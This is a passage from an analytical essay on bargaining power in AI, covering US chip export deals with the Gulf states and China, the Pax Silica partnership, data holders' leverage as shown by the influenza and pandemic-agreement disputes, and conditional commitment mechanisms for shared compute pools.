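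The US at one point planned to approve up to around 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), but raised this to up to 500,000 during the talks. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, was to receive a fifth of them, and American cloud companies would own and operate most of the rest. Some US officials felt that the US had not received enough in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

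In return, the Emirates promised to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips they received. They also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. Fortune (2025) compares that figure with annual Emirati output of roughly $540 billion. The pledge would take about a quarter of that output every year for a decade, which makes it hard to see as a spending plan. NDTV reported that the Emirates had not broken the pledge down into specific projects.

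The first approvals were much smaller than the headline figures. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* cleared G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 could expect under the agreement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, but think that more than about 400,000 H100s' worth over two years would put a Gulf company on course for data centres as large as those of the leading developers. They rate Nvidia's GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at about 2.5 H100s. If G42 took its full share in chips of that class, it would have 500,000 H100s' worth in two years, above both their threshold and the 320,000 that the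 diffusion rule would have allowed it.

Emirati officials grew frustrated with the pace of approvals, and NDTV reported that the timing of further permits would depend partly on how the Emirates' investment plans unfolded. In effect, the US government was fulfilling its side of the bargain in stages, which protected it if the Emirates failed to invest, since nobody could enforce the pledge. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it. Licensing caused only part of the delay. In Semafor's *UAE AI development faces bottlenecks, executives say*, executives said that projects were also short of power, suitable buildings and expertise, and that the war with Iran was deterring skilled workers.

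In July 2026 the Emirates obtained much better terms when the Bureau moved the country into a group that includes close US allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The Bureau also allowed the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American AI companies to receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence. Other Emirati companies still need approval. G42 and Core42 keep their status automatically until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply to keep it unless they have become US companies, and the Bureau has not explained what becoming one involves.

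The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for the upgrade, including the country's more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, its controls on re-exports and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In a separate announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it added that the Emirates had reaffirmed the promise of matching investment. The military help seems to have improved the terms for chips, though it is not part of what a data centre is worth. States that deal with one another on many subjects can use leverage from one subject in negotiations over another.

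Saudi Arabia is the closest available comparison. It received the same number of chips as the Emirates in November 2025 and also has a large investment fund, but it has only a licence, which the US government can revoke for a particular product or user. The political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), points to closer Emirati defence ties with the United States and to the American export control officer stationed in the Emirates. She thinks timing may also have played a part, since the Emirati agreement came six months earlier. Both countries have links to China, so those links do not clearly explain the difference. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference earned the Emirates better terms.

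It is also unclear how much the promised investment costs the Emirates. Suppose a buyer spends $2 billion on chips at home and must put another $2 billion into American data centres. The buyer still owns those data centres, so if they earn 6 per cent a year and the money would have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, the condition costs the buyer $40 million a year. It may cost nothing if the buyer wanted to invest in American AI anyway, as the Emirates plainly did. According to EnterpriseAM, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts.

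The United States had the stronger position, and it obtained investment, security controls and G42's withdrawal from Huawei. But the Emirates got more chips than American officials had first planned and a better legal status than Saudi Arabia. American pressure does not seem to have driven the Emirates away, at least in public. Their ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the country was not hedging or diversifying. Under the outside option principle, he gave up little bargaining power by saying so, since few people believed that the Emirates could get enough good chips elsewhere.

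The balance of leverage could change in 2027, when G42's status comes up for review. By then the Emirates will have built data centres around American chips and software, which will make it harder for them to refuse new conditions. American companies will also have money at stake there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes the result as a lock-in between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf, which he thinks would survive a change of party in Congress.

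Much of the deal is not public. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned at the outset that many of the specifics would probably stay secret and that the parties might settle some of them later. Private interests may also have mattered. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million transaction, and EnterpriseAM reports that Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether this influenced the chip approvals. Outsiders who see only the published terms could easily misjudge which kind of leverage secured the deal.

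### The attempt to make the Gulf terms general

In early 2026 the US Commerce Department considered a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Eastland (2026), *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have had a faster approval route, while foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that the department considered requiring investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes both as conditions for the largest projects, and adds that medium-sized buyers would have had to allow US inspectors on site.

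Tom's Hardware calculated that a matching requirement would effectively double the cost of chips for buyers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. This overstates the loss to a wealthy fund, for the reason given above, but it fits a company or state that can raise the money for only one data centre. The Gulf deals depended on spare capital that few other buyers have.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. A US official said that all discussions had been preliminary, while a former official said the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. The week before the withdrawal, the department had said it would not return to the diffusion rule, so it now had neither general caps nor a general price. In November 2026 the Bureau issued a broad rule that extended licensing to more countries and to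 data centres that serve Chinese companies. None of the main changes on Morrison Foerster's list involves investment in the United States.

Nobody had to comply with the draft, so it doesn't show how buyers would have responded. It does suggest that conditions one rich, willing buyer accepts are much harder to impose on dozens of countries at once, as the Biden administration had already found.

### Chips against rare earths

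Unlike the Emirates, China can hurt the United States in return. Chinese companies need advanced chips, and American manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China supplies 70 per cent of US rare earth imports. During 2025 the United States raised tariffs and tightened technology controls, while China restricted rare earth exports and stopped buying American soybeans.

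Presidents Xi and Trump agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year and appeared ready to buy soybeans again. The United States cut one set of tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent, leaving the total rate on Chinese goods at about 47 per cent. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). The analyst Tobin Marcus concluded that China had used rare earths and soybeans to force the tariffs down. The leaders did not resolve access to Nvidia's chips.

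In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with a review of each application. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers and show that it has adequate security. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Since American customers are moving on to newer chips, that ceiling will stop growing when they stop buying the H200. Nvidia also has to give the US government a quarter of its revenue from these sales.

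These terms would have given China a limited supply of an older chip while the United States kept the best ones and took a fee. But by 15 May 2026, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s to the ten Chinese buyers with approval, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). The article describes the arrangement as one that Beijing had yet to use, which suggests that the hold-up was on the Chinese side. The Chinese government may have preferred to protect its own chipmakers, or it may have rejected American conditions on who could use the chips. Either way, the offer was worth less to the Chinese government than American officials supposed, whatever it was worth to Chinese companies.

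China was also slow to deliver. In May 2026 its rare-earth exports were still about 50 per cent below their level before the restrictions. Both sides had announced a concession and then let little through, which allowed each to keep most of its leverage for the next round.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The first two meetings set up bodies to manage trade and investment and extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen the two sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, but they did not settle the disputes over chips and rare earths. The new US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect the same day, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.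 The ministry's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later that month.

Analysts disagree about who gained. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the political scientist Kuo Yu-jen says that Beijing wanted to prolong the talks, and Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group consultancy says that the United States has gained nothing strategically. China was on track to meet its soybean commitment for the year but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China badly needs to stop export controls from escalating, and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so.

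Which reading is right depends on which side loses more by waiting. In Rubinstein's model the more patient party gets the larger share. China could be patient for most of 2026 because it got roughly a fifth of its compute by renting clusters abroad, so a ban on shipping chips to China itself hurt less than it seemed to. The November rule targets those rentals. Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. If the Bureau enforces the rule, delay will hurt China more than it did before, and Garcia Herrero's reading will look stronger.

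The rule was not, however, a planned move in the negotiation. The administration tightened its controls while Congress was pressing for tougher action. A government whose threats depend on domestic politics cannot easily offer to withdraw them in return for concessions, and the other side may doubt that any such offer would last.

Each country's use of its leverage has also given the other a reason to depend on it less. Trump issued orders in 2025 to speed up mining and processing in the United States. Tech Times notes that similar efforts in 2020 and 2022 had limited results because mines and processing plants take years to build. China has a similar problem with chips, since its chipmakers' output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. Neither side is likely to become independent soon, but each expects to need the other less over time, which makes a long-term agreement harder to reach.

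### A club with the United States at the centre

While it bargained with China, the US government organised its suppliers and customers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to pressure a country. The United States needed its partners' factories, ports, minerals and capital, and the partners wanted dependable access to American technology and some protection from Chinese pressure.

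India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February 2026, becoming its tenth signatory. News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) lists skilled workers, plants that process critical minerals and investment in AI infrastructure among India's contributions. The two countries also committed to regulation that favours AI innovation, as the Trump administration wants other governments to do.

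India was not among the 18 allies under the diffusion rule, so it would have faced a cap. The same was true of Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, which together with India make up five of the nine partners the United States had by February. Membership did not lift the caps, because the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing them in May 2025, nine months before India signed. Countries that did not join were freed from the caps too. India gained a seat in a group whose members may receive better treatment later.

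On 15 November 2026 the same ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration. They described the technologies and infrastructure they consider essential to AI and agreed to share the task of protecting them, including by working together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure logistics hubs and security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's release. The department's summary includes no chip quantities or penalties. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months.

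The day after the declaration, which Singapore had signed, the Bureau filed the rule that now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that the chips would be diverted. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt if their suppliers report the sales. A Singaporean cloud company therefore faces a restriction in its own country that its American competitors there largely avoid. Membership gave the Singaporean government a way to complain, and perhaps an early warning, but no vote on US export policy.

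The United States is in much the same position as the chip holder H in the earlier example. Its partners have valuable things to offer, but they cannot replace American chips by cooperating among themselves. The United States therefore shares little of its control, and its partners have so far received mostly a promise to consult. Its leverage over them has not visibly declined, and members have pledged to help enforce controls. China's foreign ministry objected to the group, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

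### Is it wise to bargain with chips?

The argument for using chips as leverage is that few other tools would have persuaded G42 to part with Huawei, or a Gulf state to accept joint oversight of its data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think well-designed deals can protect American technology, open markets to American companies and draw undecided states closer to the United States. They also see a case for continuing to sell some computing services to Chinese customers, because customers who rely on foreign clouds remain within reach of American rules and have less reason to build or support a separate Chinese industry.

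Their support is conditional, because a government can also give up its leverage for too little in return. They recommend spreading chips among several companies, preferring American subsidiaries or joint ventures, and requiring recipients to cut financial ties with China and Russia. A deal that puts a very large cluster under the sole control of one state-backed company would permanently weaken the American position, because the buyer would then have what it had been bargaining for. On their figures, G42's full share under the agreement comes close to this, although the licences issued in 2025 did not.

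The main objection to using leverage openly is that buyers learn to avoid depending on the seller. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* observes that some countries have grown wary of American trade pressure and adopted policies of diversifying. Data centres are especially hard to switch away from, because a buyer cannot easily resell or repurpose one, and a developer can design its hardware to work best with its own models. The harder it is to switch, the more power the seller will have later and the more a careful buyer will hesitate now. Leicht therefore advises the US government to let some American developers keep some independence from it. A country that would refuse a deal publicly tied to the White House might accept one from a company, and would still be buying American technology rather than Chinese.

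The record since 2025 partly supports this worry, but less than one might expect. The Emirates committed themselves more deeply to American suppliers, and five governments that would have faced caps joined Pax Silica. The clearest resistance came from China, which already had a chip industry and something to withhold. Most other buyers had poor alternatives throughout this period, so they may have complied while quietly preparing to leave. Two years is too short for new chip factories or a switch of suppliers to show up in the figures.

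Frequent policy changes may do more damage than the pressure itself. In less than two years the US government published caps, abandoned them, drafted a worldwide licensing system, withdrew it, exempted the Emirates from licensing and imposed licensing on Singapore. A buyer that expects the terms it gets to last only a year or two will rationally offer less in return, or insist on receiving the chips before making a major concession. The United States might have gained more from a predictable rule with worse terms than from a generous one that nobody trusted, but it has not kept any rule long enough to test this.

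All of these cases involve states that had something the United States wanted. Leicht notes that an ordinary importer, without a large sovereign fund or gigawatts of spare power, is not an ambitious exporter's first choice. Some governments may have decided that they could not meet the terms on offer in 2025 and 2026 and never asked for a deal. Others may have asked quietly and received no answer. These governments leave no agreement to study, so the published deals probably make American leverage look more productive, and its use less harmful to American interests, than it was. Leicht advises such importers to work out exactly which AI capabilities they need and to form buying groups with others that want the same, so that suppliers have a reason to negotiate.

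## What can a party that holds data rather than chips demand?

A government with no chips, spare electricity or large investment fund may still hold data that AI developers want, such as hospital records or recordings of a language that few websites use. It usually can't demand much for this data unless it settles the terms before anyone else has a copy.

### Payment after copying

In the earlier example, a chip holder (H), a site holder (S) and a data holder (D) could make $120 million together, and an equal split of the gain gave D $26.7 million. Suppose D hands over its records at the start because H promises to pay once the model earns money. H can then use its copy to make $60 million alone, or $120 million with S, without D's cooperation. If H and S split the extra $60 million equally, H gets $90 million, S gets $30 million and D gets nothing. H therefore earns more by breaking its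 promise, and D should expect this.

An unpaid chip supplier can refuse the next shipment, but a data holder that has handed over its records has nothing left to withhold unless it keeps producing new ones. With a contract, it could sue, but it would have to prove that the other party used its records, which is hard once a model has learned from them along with a vast amount of other text.

D could ask for payment first, but then H must pay for records it has not examined, and sellers of poor records will also claim that theirs are good. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, mention this difficulty but worry more about price. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for a dataset is close to zero.

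Data holders are also easier to replace than chip suppliers. One data holder can serve every buyer, whereas a chip supplier can sell out and leave customers for its rivals. Suppose two hospitals hold similar records, and a developer would gain $10 million from one set and $11 million from both. If each hospital expects the other to sell, its own records add only $1 million, and splitting that equally with the developer gives the hospital $500,000.

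A party that holds data can lose its leverage when others can get the same data elsewhere, as Brazil did with virus samples in 2016. Its laws on genetic material held up foreign researchers who wanted to study the Zika outbreak there. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's terms stopped mattering once the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where US government scientists could easily get samples.

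### Ways to regain leverage

The two hospitals could refuse to sell separately. If they bargain as one and the developer gives them half of the $11 million, each gets $2.75 million instead of $500,000. But while one hospital holds out, the other could sell alone and get $5 million. The hospitals therefore need a binding agreement, or a trustee who controls both sets of records.

A holder can also release data in stages. If it delivers twelve monthly batches and stops when a payment is late, it loses at most one month's payment. Staging suits data that go out of date, such as news, because the buyer continues to need new batches. It works less well for a fixed archive, since the first few batches may teach a model most of what the developer wanted.

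A data holder can also keep the data on its own machines and let the developer train a model there. The developer takes away the trained model but not the records. The holder cannot remove what the model has learned, but it can charge for the next training run, and the developer has no copy of the data to pass on.

A data holder's demands work best when nobody else has equivalent data, because it can then refuse a deal without having to persuade its rivals to refuse too.

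### Indonesia withholds its samples

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over influenza virus samples. A sample is much like data because laboratories can grow more virus from it or read its genetic sequence, and the country that sent it cannot take it back.

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything in return. Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had provided, and WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) summarises Indonesia's complaint that poor countries gave the samples, companies in rich countries used them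 free of charge, and the poor countries could not afford the resulting products.

Indonesia controlled the next samples, though it could not undo the earlier copying. Bird flu had hit the country hard, and influenza viruses change quickly, so old samples were a poor substitute for new ones. Without new samples, WHO could not track the virus properly or keep its diagnostic tests up to date. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia did not give way.

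Both sides also cited international law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples and borrowed principles from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which requires a state's consent before others use its genetic resources. The United States replied that withholding influenza viruses would violate the International Health Regulations that were about to take effect. Fidler finds the convention a poor fit because it protects resources that a country has cultivated and wants to conserve, while everyone wants to eradicate bird flu. But no treaty in force when the dispute began clearly required Indonesia to send samples, so the other states had to negotiate.

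In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and asked WHO's director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia had secured negotiations but no guarantee of vaccines. It resumed some virus sharing that September with the main dispute unresolved, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

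### Contracts before samples

In 2011, WHO's members agreed on terms for sharing samples in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Before a company can get samples from WHO's laboratory network, it must sign a contract with WHO and commit to at least two benefits from a list. According to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, vaccine makers typically promise to donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine output to WHO as they produce it, or to reserve that much at affordable prices. Because WHO signs for all its members, a company that wants the network's samples cannot look for a member country with easier terms.

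Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, count 17 such contracts, with companies that they expect to make 87 per cent of future pandemic influenza vaccine. In the best case, WHO would receive about 11 per cent of world output, or 940 million doses in the first year. Manufacturers have also paid more than $350 million towards preparedness in 86 countries. All three work for WHO and have reason to present the framework favourably, but they concede that rich countries could undermine it by banning vaccine exports, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

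Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, is more sceptical, arguing that WHO has never secured enough from manufacturers and that the framework has not yet been tested in an influenza pandemic. Although eleven per cent is a lot for an organisation that makes no vaccines, it is not much for all the developing countries that would depend on it.

The framework also has a gap that matters to anyone who bargains with data, because its contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequences. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review from September 2026, confirms that sequences still fall outside the definition. A company that needs only the sequence can therefore use it without owing anything. During COVID-19, vaccine developers started work from a genome that researchers had published online, before they could get samples. For influenza the gap is narrower, because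 the big manufacturers have signed contracts that bind them even if they later work from sequences alone.

### The pandemic annex

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend this kind of exchange beyond influenza. Manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during pandemics and other international health emergencies, and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO at cost. None of this can start until members finish an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, because countries cannot ratify the agreement without it (Cullinan, 2026: *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

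Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025 but did not produce a text in time for the assembly of May 2026, which extended them by a year, with a new target of May 2027. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a deal. The Brazilian co-chair spoke of significant progress, and negotiators plan three more rounds in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

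The main camps are the European Union with other rich countries, and the Africa Group with the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the models that the Africa Group and the EU proposed in July. Both models include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to its sequences. They differ on who controls the material and when a user's obligations begin.

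| Point in dispute | Africa Group and its allies | EU and other rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | With national or regional institutions | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| When companies accept obligations | Before access, in standard contracts with WHO | Not in full from the earliest research; terms depend on the user and purpose |
| Access to sequences | Only for users who have accepted binding terms | Open databases, with anonymous access in some proposals |
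| When companies share benefits | In early outbreaks as well as pandemics | Some resist commitments before a pandemic |

Either camp can block a consensus. More than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Cullinan (2026), *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that regional groups from Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Caribbean insist on legal certainty, and that most of them see standard contracts as the way to get it. The EU opposes such contracts. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the approach transactional and says the annex is holding the whole agreement hostage. Rich countries warn that rigid contracts could slow research, burden small companies and push users to bypass the system.

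Developing countries can refuse to share in return. They have not accepted a legal duty to share, and one delegate told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, that they would not do so while rich countries refused access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Many countries, particularly rich ones, want states to report a dangerous new pathogen within 24 hours of identifying it, while others want to finish a national risk assessment first. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the developing countries, but also reports that negotiators largely agree on the basic sequence of assessing the risk, notifying WHO and then releasing labelled material through designated institutions.

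The dispute depends heavily on whether companies can get what they need elsewhere. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that they often can, because several countries may hold the same pathogen and one country sharing it does not stop another from doing the same. He would require companies to share benefits when they ask governments to authorise and buy their products, so nobody would need to prove which sample or sequence a company had used.

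Pakistan, speaking for a group of Eastern Mediterranean countries, answered a similar argument in November by saying that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Love's argument fits a virus that has already crossed borders, as Zika had, but it is weaker in the first weeks of an outbreak confined to one country, when a sample is worth most.

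His remedy would also shift leverage to governments with large markets. The EU can threaten to keep a vaccine out of its market, but a small country's refusal would cost the manufacturer little. Poorer countries would have to trust richer governments to impose the conditions for them.

### The United States buys access separately

While the Geneva talks continue, the United States has sought access to pathogens one country at a time. It has signed health agreements with around two dozen African countries since 2025, and at least nine have agreed to send data and specimens within five days of a request. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the US government may pass the material to up to ten American organisations, which the agreements do not name. A country that supplied the samples can buy any resulting treatment only if funds are available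 and the United States has already met its own needs.

The United States offers health aid in these deals, and African governments were already short of it. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reviewed agreements with seven countries and found that they had lost more than $800 million in health aid to American cuts in 2025. The cuts left each country with a worse alternative to a deal before the talks began. Refusing a contract in Geneva does a government little harm at first, but refusing American aid can quickly leave clinics without medicine.

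Zimbabwe left talks with the United States in February 2026 on a $367 million deal that its spokesman called "asymmetrical", according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says ‘huge concerns’ over data security in US deals* (2026). In September the United States announced that it had ended all health aid to the country. Ghana also withdrew. Zambia got better terms, and in October its health minister announced that a revised agreement, with $1.5 billion from the United States over five years, would not oblige Zambia to share specimens or individual health data.

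Zambia may have had more to bargain with. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that American officials had linked the health package to access to Zambia's minerals. Without the full terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Zambia resisted the demand or made a different concession.

Human Rights Watch warns that these agreements threaten the Geneva negotiations, and the example of the two hospitals shows why. More than 80 countries may insist on contracts before they grant access, but a company that can get the same pathogen through one bilateral deal has less reason to sign one. Each government that accepts American terms in exchange for aid weakens the others' position later.

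### Collective bargaining over training data

Writers, publishers and researchers face a harder version of this problem, because AI developers have already trained models on text copied from the internet, some of it pirated. These producers can now withhold mainly their unpublished work and the right to use it. Vincent and colleagues propose that they bargain through trusted intermediaries, much as workers bargain through unions. An intermediary would pool its members' material and negotiate payment, permitted uses and reports on how the developer used the data. It would also try to stop companies from scraping the same material.

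The legal obstacle is competition law, because sellers who agree on terms and refuse to deal separately can look like a cartel. One proposal is for competition authorities to publish guidance or rules that protect such groups. Its proponents accept that labour could also form harmful cartels, but think the imbalance between AI companies and individual producers is the bigger danger. Producers would also need better estimates of what their data add to a model to tell a good offer from a bad one.

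Vincent and colleagues argue that public data most benefit those with the most money to exploit them, though supporters of open data would say that publishing information spreads power by letting everyone use it. The intermediaries that Vincent and colleagues propose could release material gradually, or license it freely to everyone except the market leaders. Refusing only the leaders matters because refusing everyone would also hurt small developers, who are less able to pay.

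This is only a proposal, and the virus dispute suggests it would be hard to carry out. WHO already ran the laboratory network that supplied companies with samples, yet reaching agreement took more than four years. Most producers of text have no comparable body controlling access to their work. Collective bargaining looks more promising for holders of records that have never been public, and for producers such as news organisations, whose supply is scattered but whose new material developers need regularly.

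### Compute or model access as payment

A data holder might want computing time or access to a model more than cash. Clare and colleagues describe subsidised cloud computing, lower prices for poorer regions and compute pools shared by several countries as ways to spread AI's benefits, but a ministry with valuable records could also ask for them in exchange for its data. Such a deal may be easier to reach than a cash deal, because giving one more customer access to an existing model can cost the developer much less than the access is worth to the customer.

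Payment in kind can again leave a data holder waiting to be paid after its data has been copied. Suppose a health ministry trades its records for five years of computing time. The developer can copy the records in a week, but the ministry receives most of the computing time in later years. If the developer raises its prices or leaves the country in the second year, the ministry cannot take the records back. The ministry would be safer releasing a fifth of the records each year, or requiring the developer to train on the ministry's machines. It could also ask for part of its payment in staff training, chips or a downloadable model, which it would keep if the deal ended.

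### Does sharing AI's benefits deepen dependence?

Many countries have too little valuable data to bargain for access, so some researchers and companies want the leading AI states and developers to share more than a bargain would require. Clare and colleagues argue that advanced AI could raise growth and improve health care and farming, but that markets may bring it to poor countries slowly. Sharing could also help countries build their own systems. It could benefit the leading states too, by winning them allies and by making it less harmful to fall behind in an AI race, which might reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

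*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that sharing AI benefits will probably reinforce the present concentration of power. The United States and China supply most of the technology and compete for influence, so a recipient has to choose one and then depends on it. Wiaterek and Snoeij also point to global health, where developing countries have usually given access to their genetic resources without receiving the resulting products. The influenza framework partly answers this objection, since manufacturers have signed contracts and paid hundreds of millions of dollars under it. But they did so because WHO controlled access to samples, and countries that only receive AI benefits have no comparable leverage over their suppliers.

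Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore want poorer countries to identify their own leverage. Their example is India, which they describe as the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India could demand access to the most advanced systems and the means to develop its own. Market access is better leverage than data in one respect, because a government can withdraw it if a company breaks its word. Few countries have a market that large, although a regional alliance might.

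Clare and colleagues share the worry about dependence, but note that leading states may see it as an advantage. How serious the worry is depends on what a country would do without the subsidy. If it would buy the same hosted systems at full price, the subsidy saves money and adds little dependence. If the subsidy persuades it to abandon a local system that could have worked, it loses an outside option it may need later. Help with chips, training and datasets would reduce that risk, but leading states are likely to resist such help most because it would let other countries build powerful systems.

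## How can promises of the form "I will if you will" bring parties in?

Many deals over shared resources stall because each party waits for the others to commit first. A hospital may withhold its records until a company supplies computing time, while the company withholds the time until it has the records. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. If a buyer can prove that it cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller must take that price or lose the sale. The commitment works only if the seller hears of it in time and believes it.

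Schelling's buyer commits in order to get a better price, but a party can also commit in order to reassure the others. For example, a government can pass a law that commits it to pay its share of a cluster once other governments have passed similar laws. This gives the others a reason to follow, and the government pays nothing extra if they don't.

### A pool of three states

Suppose three states give computing time to a common pool and publish everything they make with it, so that each benefits from the whole pool. Gifts and benefits are measured in units of $10 million. A state's payoff is the total in the pool minus half the square of its own gift. The gift is squared because a state gives up little with the first hours, which come from idle chips, while later hours take chips away from valuable work.

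A state that thinks only of itself gives 1, because it would lose more than it gained by giving any more. If all three do this, the pool holds 3 and each state gets 2.5. If each gave 3, the pool would hold 9 and each would get 4.5, the most they can get from equal gifts.

A plain promise to give 3 will not get all three states to give 3. If two states keep the promise and the third gives 1, the pool holds 7. The third state gets 6.5, and the two that kept their word get 2.5 each, the same as with no deal. Each state can work this out in advance, so each gives 1.

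Now suppose that each state binds itself to give 3 if both others give 3, and otherwise to give 1. If all three do this, each gives 3. A state that refuses can no longer get 6.5, because the other two then give only 1, which leaves it with 2.5. The first state to bind itself takes no risk, because until the others follow it gives only what it would have given anyway.

### From a single promise to a schedule

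Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, turns "I will if you will" promises into a general mechanism. Each party submits a conditional commitment function, a schedule of how much it will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. The schedules are binding, and all parties submit them at the same time. A set of contributions is consistent if no party contributes more than its schedule allows, given what the others contribute. The largest consistent set becomes binding on everyone.

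A party's schedule must never promise less when the others give more. This guarantees a single largest consistent set of gifts, because if two sets are consistent, taking the larger gift for each party produces another consistent set. Choosing the largest set also solves the problem of who goes first. The three states' promises are consistent with gifts of 3 each, but also with 1 each, where every state waits for the others.

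Heitzig proves two theorems about what rational parties would do. One covers Nash equilibria, in which no party can gain by changing its own schedule alone. Any set of gifts that leaves nobody worse off than without the mechanism can result from such an equilibrium. The parties make their promises conditional on exactly that set, so anyone who backs out loses the others' extra gifts.

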